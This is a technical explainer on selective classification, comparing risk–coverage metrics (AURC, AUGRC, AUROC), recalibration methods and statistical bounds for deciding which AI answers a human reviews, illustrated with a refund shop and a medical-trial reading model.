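An operator uses one confidence threshold at a time, so the most useful figures usually come from a single point on the curve, often called a working point. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways of choosing it. The operator can fix the coverage and look for the lowest selective risk, or set a limit on selective risk and look for the highest coverage.

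Fixing coverage suits an organisation with a set number of reviewers. If the shop's staff can look at 20 percent of requests, coverage has to be 0.8, and the measure is selective risk at that coverage. This risk is 0.0256 for Li's model and 0.25 for score C. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies language models that may abstain from scientific questions, reports risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9. *ShiftGuard* uses coverages of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

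Two confidence scores are easy to compare at the same coverage, because the number of reviews is the same and only the errors differ. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One score was the network's highest output probability. The other measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. At 60 percent coverage, the error rate was 10 percent with the first score and more than 20 percent with the second.

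Setting a maximum error rate suits an organisation that has promised its customers or a regulator a certain quality. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote a procedure that searches past cases for the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the error rate within a given limit, allowing for chance. On a smaller set of images, their network answered 78.6 percent of new cases with a limit of 1 percent, 84.7 percent with a limit of 2 percent, and 96.0 percent with a limit of 5 percent. The observed error rates stayed within the limits. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same procedure for software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, and treats a score as more informative if it gives higher coverage at the same limit.

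A limit on selective risk is easy to confuse with the threshold that costs imply, but it limits the average error rate of the accepted answers, not the risk of each one. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, then under the cost formula a person should review any case with more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Setting the limit on selective risk at 5 percent would accept too many answers, because the many safe ones at the top of the ranking keep the average low. Li's model, for example, has a selective risk of 2.56 percent when it accepts 975 answers. To raise that to 5 percent, the gate would have to accept further answers of which at least 15 percent or so are wrong, and at those costs a person should review all of them.

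Some uses need both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), on deciding which updates to accept when training a model, requires a candidate threshold to meet both limits. Its strictest threshold lowered the risk to 0.0108 but failed because its coverage was too low in every training run.

### Summing up the whole curve in one number

Researchers who compare many scores often don't know which working point a user will want, so they average over the curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. If R_k is the selective risk after accepting the k most confident cases, then

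AURC = (1/n) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n)

A lower area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is better. For score C, the AURC is 0.164, the mean of the last column in the ten-request table. A score unrelated to the errors would, on average, have an AURC equal to the overall error rate, which is 0.3 here.

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the errors have to come in somewhere as coverage approaches 1. For a large sample and an overall error rate e, the area for a perfect ranking is approximately

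e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

Excess AURC is the actual AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. Geifman and colleagues introduced it so that results on different problems could be compared. With only ten requests, the exact figure for a perfect ranking is 0.065, so score C has an excess of 0.100. Li's model has an AURC of 0.0128, of which 0.0100 is excess.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination from the first section, is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score. For score C, seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in six of them and the right answer in the other 15, so AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714.

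Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a further summary called AUGRC. It replaces selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by the number of all cases instead of the number of accepted cases. At 40 percent coverage, score C has one accepted error, so its generalized risk is 1/10 where its selective risk is 1/4. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, and for errors that are simply right or wrong it follows from the accuracy and AUROC:

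AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For score C, the AUGRC is 0.286 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.105. This is the share of all cases that become accepted errors, averaged over every possible coverage. Li's model has an AUGRC of 0.0105, or about ten accepted errors per 1,000 questions on average. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.88 for this model.

Which score is better can depend on the summary. Suppose the shop has a second score, D, for the same ten answers. D ranks the three wrong answers 3rd, 9th and 10th, while C ranks them 4th, 8th and 9th. The costs in the table assume a $5 review and the best threshold for each score.

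| | Score C | Score D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.164 | 0.174 | C |
| Excess AURC | 0.100 | 0.109 | C |
| AUROC | 0.714 | 0.762 | D |
| AUGRC | 0.105 | 0.095 | D |
| Selective risk at 30 percent coverage | 0 | 0.333 | C |
| Selective risk at 80 percent coverage | 0.250 | 0.125 | D |
| Lowest cost if an error costs $20 | $35 | $30 | D |
| Lowest cost if an error costs $50 | $35 | $40 | C |

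Score D is better for a shop that wants to accept most requests, because it ranks two of the three errors last, but score C is better for a shop that accepts only the safest few. C has the lower AURC because AURC gives heavy weight to gates with low coverage, where a single error is a large share of the accepted cases. AUROC depends only on how many pairs are in the wrong order, and D has five such pairs while C has six.

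AURC also mixes the model's accuracy with the quality of its ranking. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but has a useless confidence score has an AURC of 0.050, and so does a model that is right 70 percent of the time and ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A gate can remove all of the less accurate model's errors by sending 30 percent of its cases to people, but it can't lower the error rate among the answers it accepts from the more accurate model. The more accurate model still costs less if an error costs less than six reviews, because its 50 errors per 1,000 cases then cost less than the 300 reviews the other model needs. AUGRC, for which lower is better, is 0.025 for the more accurate model and 0.045 for the other, so it ranks them in the wrong order when an error costs more than six reviews.

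Subtracting the area for a perfect ranking does not fully separate ranking quality from accuracy. A confidence score that ranks answers at random has an excess AURC of 0.049 if the model is right 95 percent of the time and 0.250 if it is right 70 percent of the time. AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases, but it does not measure accuracy, so it can be higher for a model that makes far more errors.

### The argument over AURC

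Traub and colleagues argue that AURC is a poor summary, even though it is the most common one. They begin with five requirements for any measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking, because a system can avoid undetected failures by making fewer errors or by catching more of them.
- It should improve whenever one of these two improves and the other stays the same.
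- Its view of ranking quality should be easy to interpret, like that of AUROC, which depends on how many swaps separate a ranking from a perfect one.
- It should work with any confidence score, including scores that do not come from the model's own output.
- It should allow other definitions of error than simply right or wrong.

"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" finds that only AUGRC meets all five of its requirements for a metric. AURC fails the requirements for monotonic improvement and interpretability. AUROC fails because it ignores accuracy. The Brier score fails partly because it also depends on calibration, so it can get worse even when the ranking hasn't changed.

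They criticize AURC for putting too much weight on errors made with high confidence. An error at rank k of n is among the accepted cases at every coverage from k/n upwards, and it adds 1/k to the selective risk at rank k, 1/(k + 1) at the next rank, and so on. Among 1,000 requests, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500, compared with twice as much for AUGRC.

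Traub and colleagues show the consequences with three rankings of 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the second has a better AURC. The third has lower accuracy and AUROC than the first, yet its AURC is the best of the three. The first ranking has the worst AURC because of one confident error near the top.

They found the same thing in a test of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One system had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. Four of the first system's 446 errors, all made with high confidence, produced the first four peaks in its curve. The photographs behind such confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In a shop, if an employee recorded one correct refund as a mistake and the agent was very sure about it, that entry could decide which of two scores has the better AURC.

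To see how often the choice of measure matters, Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They resampled each test set 500 times and ranked the scores by both measures. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable under each measure, so random variation in the test data is unlikely to explain the changes.

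The experiment shows that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure is right. That depends on what we require of a measure, and two requirements nearly determine the answer. If the number of swaps defines ranking quality, and a measure must improve with ranking quality, then for a model with fixed accuracy it must put scores in the same order as AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, reaches the same conclusion from the formula for AUGRC. Because it compared two scores from one model, it did not count AUGRC as an independent check on AUROC. Under these requirements, score D is better than score C at any cost ratio, although C is cheaper for a shop whose errors cost $50.

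Other researchers want the extra weight on confident errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps excess AURC as a main measure because confident errors stay accepted while the gate defers less confident cases. It also notes that two scores with equal AUROC can differ in how many errors they have among their most confident predictions. In its tests, AUGRC and excess AURC mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

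Both weightings have some justification, but neither matches how a gate treats errors. If a shop accepts 80 percent of 1,000 requests, errors at ranks 1 and 700 do the same harm because both get through, while an error at rank 900 does none because staff see it. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC for developing and comparing methods. For a particular application, they recommend selective risk at the chosen threshold, and they suggest a partial AUGRC when some range of coverage is known to be irrelevant.

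### What AURC estimates

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, gave AURC a more exact meaning. Most papers calculate it from a test set and do not say what it would be for the whole population of cases. Zhou and colleagues define that population value and prove that it is an ordinary average of the errors with a weight on each case. If a share G of all cases have a confidence no higher than the case in question, its weight is

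−ln(1 − G)

AURC weights each error by where the case falls in the confidence ranking, so confident errors count more than doubtful ones. The weight is 4.6 at the edge of the top 1 percent, 0.69 in the middle of the ranking, and 0.11 at the edge of the bottom 10 percent. Because the weights average 1, AURC equals the overall error rate if errors are equally common at every confidence level.

The formula makes the disagreement with Traub and colleagues easier to judge. The most confident tenth of cases carries 33 percent of the total weight in AURC and 19 percent in AUGRC. Whether a third is too much depends on the application, but anyone who reports AURC can now use the formula to state exactly what they are averaging.

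Zhou and colleagues also examined how well a finite test set estimates the population AURC. The usual estimate is slightly biased, but it approaches the true value as the sample grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n). Ten times as many cases reduce the error by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary average. In experiments on photographs and product reviews, with samples of 8 to 1,024 cases, the estimates approached the value for the full test set as the samples grew. Another formula, SELE, which other researchers had proposed as a lower bound for AURC, was often far too low and did not reliably improve with more data.

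The largest weights, which belong to the most confident cases, are the hardest to estimate. As the sample grows, the uncertainty in the weight soon becomes negligible for a case in the middle of the ranking, but it does not shrink at all for the most confident case, because nobody can tell from the sample how much of the population lies above it. This uncertainty and the mislabelled photographs that Traub and colleagues found are good reasons to check the few most confident errors by hand before trusting a difference in AURC.

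Two published AURC values may still not be comparable. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim that one method of spotting unreliable reasoning in language models was better than several alternatives that need little compute. The original paper had not stated the range of coverage for its AURC. For one combination of model and test, the claim held when the area stopped at 73.7 percent coverage but failed when it covered the whole curve. *Audit-First VAPO* therefore treats an area as meaningful only when it is reported with the working points and covers a stated range that all the methods share.

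Pooling predictions from separately trained models can also change the AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained its classifier five times on different parts of the data and recalibrated the probabilities separately each time. It notes that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate values, because the confidence scores are on slightly different scales. A shop that combines requests from before and after a model update would have the same problem.

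### What the curve leaves out

A risk–coverage curve does not depend on whether the stated probabilities are right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that AUGRC stays the same under any rescaling of the confidence scores that keeps the order of the cases, so it measures discrimination and not calibration. The same is true of AURC, AUROC and the curve itself.

Li's results include a small gap between stated and observed success that the curve doesn't show. The model gave 966 answers a probability above 0.93, with a mean of 0.984, which implies about 15 errors, but 25 of the answers were wrong. The model's expected calibration error is only 0.0168, and part of the gap could be chance. The curve correctly reports the errors at 80 percent coverage, but a reviewer who planned from the stated probabilities would have expected about ten fewer.

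The curve also gives every error the same weight. The 25 accepted errors in Li's table would cost the shop $500 if they were refunds on $20 phone covers and $22,500 if they were refunds on $900 laptops, but the curve would be the same. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative area measure that weights each wrong answer by its severity. They prove that it can distinguish between systems that are equally accurate but whose errors have different consequences. Someone has to estimate the severity of each error, and in their benchmark of 15,000 questions, language models did this and humans checked a selection. A later section covers ways to measure serious errors.

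The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) can hide a problem at the threshold that matters, because it also includes thresholds no one would use. A team that can review a fifth of its requests doesn't need to know the risk at 5 percent coverage, yet AURC gives that point as much weight as any other. *One Score, Two Decisions* contains an example from a task of matching terms in text to database entries. One score was slightly ahead over the whole curve, but the other was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at the working point of 10 percent. There were too few data to settle either difference, but the area alone would not have shown the possible gap at the working point.

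Selective risk measures errors only among the accepted cases, not what happens to the rest. Li also tried passing the least confident answers to a larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, instead of a person. With 20 percent of the questions deferred, the accepted answers contained the same 25 errors as before. But the deferred questions were hard for the larger model too. It got 76 of the 243 wrong, compared with 64 for the original model, so total errors rose from 89 to 101. With 10 percent deferred, the total was 81, which Li does not claim as an improvement over 89.

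## Can recalibration repair a score that separates right from wrong poorly?

Recalibration changes the confidence a system attaches to its answers without changing the answers. It takes little compute and can bring expected calibration error close to zero. But the usual methods keep the cases in the same order of confidence, or nearly the same, and the risk–coverage curve depends only on that order. If the shop's score ranks many wrong refunds above right ones, it will normally still do so after recalibration.

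### Two ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling works on a classifier's raw outputs, one number per option, which a function called the softmax turns into probabilities. The method divides every raw output z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before that step:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that an operator who sees only the probabilities can still apply a temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the damaged parcel case from the first section, the agent's confidence in a refund was 0.64. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.45, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.88. The refund stays the top option at every temperature, so the agent's accuracy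 doesn't change.

A developer chooses T by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the right option), on labelled cases that the model did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best temperature if the model gets at least one of these cases wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best temperature shrinks towards zero, which pushes the confidence of every answer to 1. This could easily happen to a shop that fits the temperature on 40 easy requests. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

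Isotonic regression needs only the confidence scores and the outcomes. The developer sorts the cases by score and treats each as its own group. Wherever a group has a higher success rate than the group with the next higher confidence, the developer merges the two, and continues until success rates never fall as confidence rises. Each group's success rate becomes the new confidence for every case in it. For score C on the ten requests from the last section, this produces three groups.

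| Old confidence | Right | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

At the shop's threshold of 0.75, the gate costs $40 with the old scores. With the new scores, it accepts one more request and costs $35, the lowest cost the shop could find by searching. Ten cases are far too few in practice, since the new confidence of 1.00 is based on only three requests.

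### Why the curve stays where it was

Rescaling the scores without changing the order of the cases leaves the curve and its summary measures unchanged. Every old threshold has a counterpart on the new scale that accepts the same cases, so the lowest cost achievable with any threshold also stays the same.

Isotonic regression is a slight exception because it merges some scores into ties. Score C had ten possible thresholds and now has three, at coverages of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. All three points lie on the old curve. If the shop fills in the rest of the curve by averaging over random orderings of the tied cases, AURC drops from 0.164 to 0.120. This drop isn't evidence of a better ranking, because the merging used the outcomes of these same ten requests. On new requests, merging discards any real order within each tied group.

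*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) advises against histogram binning, which gives every case in a bin the same confidence, and cites Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), who found that it consistently lowered AUROC. The shop can avoid this loss by ranking requests with the old score and using the recalibrated score only for probabilities.

### When temperature changes the order

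With two options, confidence depends only on the difference between two raw outputs, so changing the temperature can't change how cases rank by confidence. That ranking can change when there are three or more options. The table restates a numerical example from Rabanser and Papernot in terms of the shop.

| | Refund | Replacement | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
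| Request 2, temperature 1 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Request 1, temperature 3 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Request 2, temperature 3 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Request 1 has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 but the lower at a temperature of 3. Raising the temperature moves probability towards the weaker options, and in Request 1 both alternatives are well behind the refund.

The fact that any two cases change places only at isolated temperatures doesn't show that such swaps matter little, though Rabanser and Papernot argue that it does. Two cases have swapped once the temperature passes their crossing point, and a test set of 45,000 images contains about a billion pairs. Experiments are needed to measure how many of those pairs cross.

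*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) tested confidence scores on 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. It measured normalised AURC, which divides a score's excess AURC by that of a random ranking, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The table gives the results for EfficientNet-V2-XL, which Cattelan and Silva picked because its confidence score was unusually bad, and for VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

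| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Same, temperature chosen by cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Same, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Highest raw output after normalising | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Temperature scaling alone cut the normalised AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by more than half, but only when the researchers chose the temperature to reduce it. It had no effect for VGG16. So recalibration can't improve a ranking if it takes one score and keeps its order, but temperature scaling sometimes can.

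Rabanser and Papernot describe a disagreement over whether calibration helps a system abstain. Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that it can make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling can help. According to Cattelan and Silva, the results of Galil and colleagues were mixed, with some models improving and others getting worse. We would expect mixed results if developers choose the temperature by cross-entropy, which does not measure how cases rank against each other. Any change in the ranking is then a side effect and may help or hurt. Zhu and colleagues also found that label smoothing and mixup, two training techniques that soften the labels, were harmful. These techniques alter the network itself, so they can change its answers as well as their ranking.

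### A better function of the same outputs

The last row of the table is the repair that Cattelan and Silva recommend. It subtracts the mean from the raw outputs, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest:

score = (z_max − mean) / (Σ_k |z_k − mean|^p)^(1/p)

The developer tunes the exponent p on labelled cases, and on ImageNet fewer than 500 images were enough to come close to the best result. Before the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL had an error rate of at least 5 percent at every coverage, so no threshold could meet a 2 percent limit. After the repair, it met that limit at 55.3 percent coverage. The repaired score uses no new information about the image. The network seems to have spread too much probability over its least likely classes, which distorted the highest probability, and a large p reduces the influence of those classes.

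Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably under this kind of tuning. For the other 26, the highest probability was already as good as anything the researchers tried. The highest probability is one way to summarize a classifier's thousand outputs, and a different summary may rank cases better. This also applies to current language models. However, the proportion that improved is weak evidence about them, because all 84 were image classifiers from 2023 or earlier.

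A shop can use this only if it has access to those outputs. If its agent just writes "85 percent", the shop has to get another signal, such as agreement between repeated runs. A score that ranks answers better may also be worse calibrated. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, the normalised scores that could still serve as probabilities were often no better calibrated than before, and some were worse. It therefore makes sense to find the score that best ranks right answers above wrong ones, and then apply isotonic regression to it.

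### Where the rest of the gap comes from

A poor score is only one reason why a gate falls short of a perfect one. Rabanser and Papernot define the gap at a given coverage as the accuracy that a perfect ranking would have among accepted cases minus the accuracy that the gate actually has. Li's model for reading medical trials, for example, has a gap of 0.0256 at 80 percent coverage, because a perfect ranking would accept no errors there. Averaged over all coverages, the gap is the excess AURC. Their error budget attributes it to five sources:

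- Label noise, where the right answer is uncertain even with all the evidence. Two employees might decide differently about the same photos of a parcel.
- A limited model, which gives worse answers than the evidence allows.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average chance of being right among the best possible selection, minus the same average among the cases the gate accepts.
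- Finite data, which makes the threshold and the measured accuracy uncertain. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
- Distribution shift and flaws of implementation, such as imperfect training or scores rounded so coarsely that many are equal.

The budget is more useful as a list of causes than as a sum, because its terms overlap, as the paper acknowledges, and the published definition of the model term seems to contain a mistake. Suppose a refund is right for 40 percent of requests, nothing distinguishes those requests from the rest, and the model always chooses a refund. At 40 percent coverage the gap is 0.6. Label noise accounts for 0.4 of it, but under the published definitions both the model term and the ranking term are zero. Measuring the model term as accuracy lost against the best possible classifier accounts for the remaining 0.2.

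Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compare ways of reducing the gap. The ensemble averages five separately trained networks. Self-adaptive training adjusts the labels of doubtful examples while the network learns. The figures are excess AURC followed by ECE. They also appear in Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
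|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling cut the small network's ECE by a factor of almost 18 but barely changed its gap. A developer choosing by ECE would pick temperature scaling over the ensemble, even though the ensemble's gap is nearly a quarter smaller. Self-adaptive training also had a smaller gap than temperature scaling, although its ECE was more than ten times as high.

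Rabanser and Papernot attribute the ensemble's advantage to reordering. Reordering probably explains part of it, but excess AURC also tends to fall when a model makes fewer errors, and averaging several networks usually improves accuracy. Cattelan and Silva cite research suggesting that ensembles may simply be better predictors and not especially good at estimating uncertainty.

The same problem affects a smaller test on language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, excess AURC was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version, which Rabanser and Papernot take as evidence that a more capable model narrows the gap. But accuracy also rose from 59.6 to 74.5 percent. Dividing each model's excess AURC by that of a random ranking at the same accuracy gives about 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger. On a second exam, ARC-Challenge,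 both come to about 0.35. The larger model would make a better gate because it is wrong less often, but its confidence is no better at picking out its errors.

### Calibration among accepted cases only

The model acts without a human only on the cases the gate accepts, so one might want calibration only on those cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines this as selective calibration, meaning that 80 percent of the accepted cases with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other confidence value. If the gate is a threshold on the same score, this is ordinary calibration above the threshold. It becomes a separate goal when another model, called a selector, decides which cases to accept.

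Fisch and colleagues train a selector to reject cases whose confidence is unreliable, even if it is high. In lung cancer screening, for example, a patient with a 30 percent risk will probably not develop cancer, so "no cancer" is likely to be a correct prediction, but a doctor planning treatment needs to know that the risk is 30 percent. They train the selector on altered copies of the training data to expose it to many kinds of miscalibration. It lowered calibration error among accepted cases, averaged over coverage, by 18 to 25 percent compared with selecting by confidence and similar rules.

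Pitassi, Zemel and colleagues (2024) train the selector and the recalibration method together. Methods such as temperature scaling have only one or a few adjustable numbers, often too few to fit a varied set of cases. If the selector can reject the cases that fit badly, the remaining cases are easier to recalibrate.

Neither method is designed to screen out errors, and Pitassi and colleagues warn that accuracy among accepted cases can fall. Suppose the shop's staff can review half of 1,000 requests. The agent reports a confidence of 0.55 on 500 of them and gets 55 percent right. On the other 500, it reports 0.95 and gets 85 percent right. A selector trained only for calibration would accept the 0.55 group, where confidence matches accuracy but 225 refunds are wrong. An ordinary gate would accept the 0.95 group, which is overconfident by 10 points but has only 75 errors. For a handoff, a calibration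 selector makes more sense as a preliminary check. It could defer requests whose confidence the shop can't trust, and the shop could then apply the cost threshold to the rest.

### Is the scale wrong or the order?

Before recalibrating, the shop can check whether it would help by finding the threshold that would have cost the least on past requests. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't get below that cost on those requests. If that cost is acceptable but a threshold computed from the formula costs much more, the scale is wrong and recalibration should fix it. If even the lowest cost is too high, the shop needs a different signal or a better agent.

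Sometimes that signal is already in the shop's records. In the first section, a score of 0.8 meant 90 percent success on damaged parcels and 60 percent on parcels that never arrived. If the shop has 500 requests of each type with that score, recalibrating them together gives every request 0.75, and the shop faces a cost of $5,000 whether staff review all of them or none. Recalibrating each type separately gives 0.9 for damaged parcels and 0.6 for missing ones. The shop then reviews only the missing parcels, for $2,500, and loses $1,000 to errors on the damaged ones, for a total of $3,500. Separate recalibration helps because it uses the type of request, which the original score didn't reflect.

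Rabanser and Papernot describe a more general way to look for such information. A developer trains a second model to predict the first one's errors from its internal features, then checks whether these predictions beat the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, they clearly beat the highest class probability, with or without temperature scaling, but barely beat the ensemble's score. The comparison uses squared error, which the second model can also reduce just by correcting the score's scale. The shop should therefore recalibrate its score before running this test, and treat only the remaining advantage as evidence that the cases could be ranked better.

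## How can rare, costly or concentrated errors above the threshold be measured?

A run of accepted cases without errors limits how high the true error rate can be, but never proves that it is zero. Li's model for reading medical trials made no errors in its 427 most confident answers. If its true error rate at that confidence were p, the chance of 427 right answers in a row would be (1 − p)^427. That chance is 5 percent when p is 0.7 percent, so 0.7 percent is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. For n accepted cases without an error, the bound is

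1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The table gives the number of accepted cases needed to show that the error rate is below a limit, depending on how many errors are found among them. The last row is rounded.

| Limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |

Even a good gate often fails such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, a sample of 299 accepted cases has only a 22 percent chance of containing no errors. A team that wants to show a rate below 1 percent should therefore plan to sample many more than 299 cases.

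The bound also assumes independent cases. Li's 1,218 test questions come from 333 articles, and a model that misreads one article can get several answers wrong. Li allowed for this elsewhere by resampling whole articles instead of single questions. The 427 answers probably carry less information than 427 independent ones would, so the bound of 0.7 percent is probably somewhat too low.

### Choosing the threshold on the same cases

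The simple bound holds only if the shop fixed the threshold before looking at the outcomes. Suppose it wants an error rate below 1 percent and tries three thresholds on the same past requests. They accept 299, 473 and 628 requests, so by the table they pass with at most zero, one and two errors respectively. If the true error rate is 1 percent at all three, each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is 9 percent. Trying more thresholds raises that chance further.

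In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tried 100 thresholds for each of three small language models answering science questions, and kept the most lenient one whose upper bound on the error rate was within a 10 percent limit. The error rate should have exceeded the limit in at most 5 percent of trials, but it did so in 9 to 11 percent. The excess is more likely to come from choosing among 100 thresholds, together with chance variation in the test questions, than from small samples, which is their explanation. Small samples make the bound loose, and a loose bound should cause fewer violations.

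The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of requests and compute the bound on another. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of medical triage, uses three separate sets of patient labels: one to correct for how common the condition is, one to set the thresholds, and one only to evaluate the decisions.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses the same cases to choose the threshold and to test it. The thresholds are tested in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, until one fails, and the gate uses the last one that passed. A threshold whose true error rate is over the limit can be chosen only if the first such threshold in the order passes by luck. The chance of that is at most 5 percent, however many thresholds are tested. The first threshold has to accept enough cases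 to be able to pass. If it accepts only 200, it can't pass a 1 percent limit even with no errors.

### A threshold with a guaranteed limit

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for limiting selective risk uses a faster search and a stricter test at each step:

1. The developer sets a limit on selective risk, such as 1 percent, and an allowed chance of failure, such as 5 percent.
2. The developer sorts m labelled cases by confidence and divides the allowed chance by the number of steps in the search, which is log₂ m rounded up. With 1,000 cases there are ten steps, and each gets 0.5 percent.
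3. The search tries the confidence of the middle case as the threshold and counts the errors, k, among the N accepted cases. The upper bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only 0.5 percent:

   Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(N, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(N−j) = 0.005

4. If b is below the limit, the search moves to a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining cases. Otherwise it moves to a higher one.
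5. After the last step, the procedure returns a threshold and its bound.

Dividing the allowance increases the number of cases needed. At 0.5 percent per step, showing an error rate below 1 percent takes 528 error-free cases instead of 299. Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed a total failure chance of only 0.1 percent in their experiment on small photographs, and set the threshold on about 5,000 images. With a limit of 2 percent, the error rate above the chosen threshold was 1.60 percent on those images, with an upper bound of 1.99 percent.

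The true selective risk is guaranteed to stay within the returned bound, except for the small chance of failure set at the start. This guarantee requires labelled and future cases to be independent draws from the same population, and it fails when conditions change. The operator must also check the returned bound, because a score that ranks cases badly can leave the bound far above the limit.

The published proof also has a gap. It treats every threshold as fixed, but the search picks each one after seeing results on the same cases. This doesn't matter if the error rate rises steadily as the threshold falls, but on real risk–coverage curves the error rate sometimes falls too. Kotte's fixed order avoids the problem.

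Some error limits cannot be met without many reviews. Kotte shows that if a model has an error rate μ and the limit on errors among the cases it keeps is α, the gate must defer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, even if the confidence score ranks them perfectly. An agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time must therefore defer at least 9.1 percent of requests to meet a 1 percent limit. Real scores rank cases imperfectly, so they require more deferrals. Kotte tested 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and strict limit, and the best of three bounds certified a threshold for only 80 of them.

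### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits an average instead. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, begin with a loss for each case that never grows as the rule becomes stricter. For a handoff gate, the loss can be 1 if the gate accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With n labelled cases, the method picks the most lenient threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

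The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case, whose outcome is still unknown, as an accepted error. The expected loss on that case is then at most α if it is exchangeable with the labelled cases, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely.

For the gate that accepts 427 of Li's 1,218 questions, the left side is 1/1,219, or 0.08 percent. This is much lower than the 0.7 percent bound for the same answers because it limits generalized risk, which is calculated over all questions, and because the limit holds only on average.

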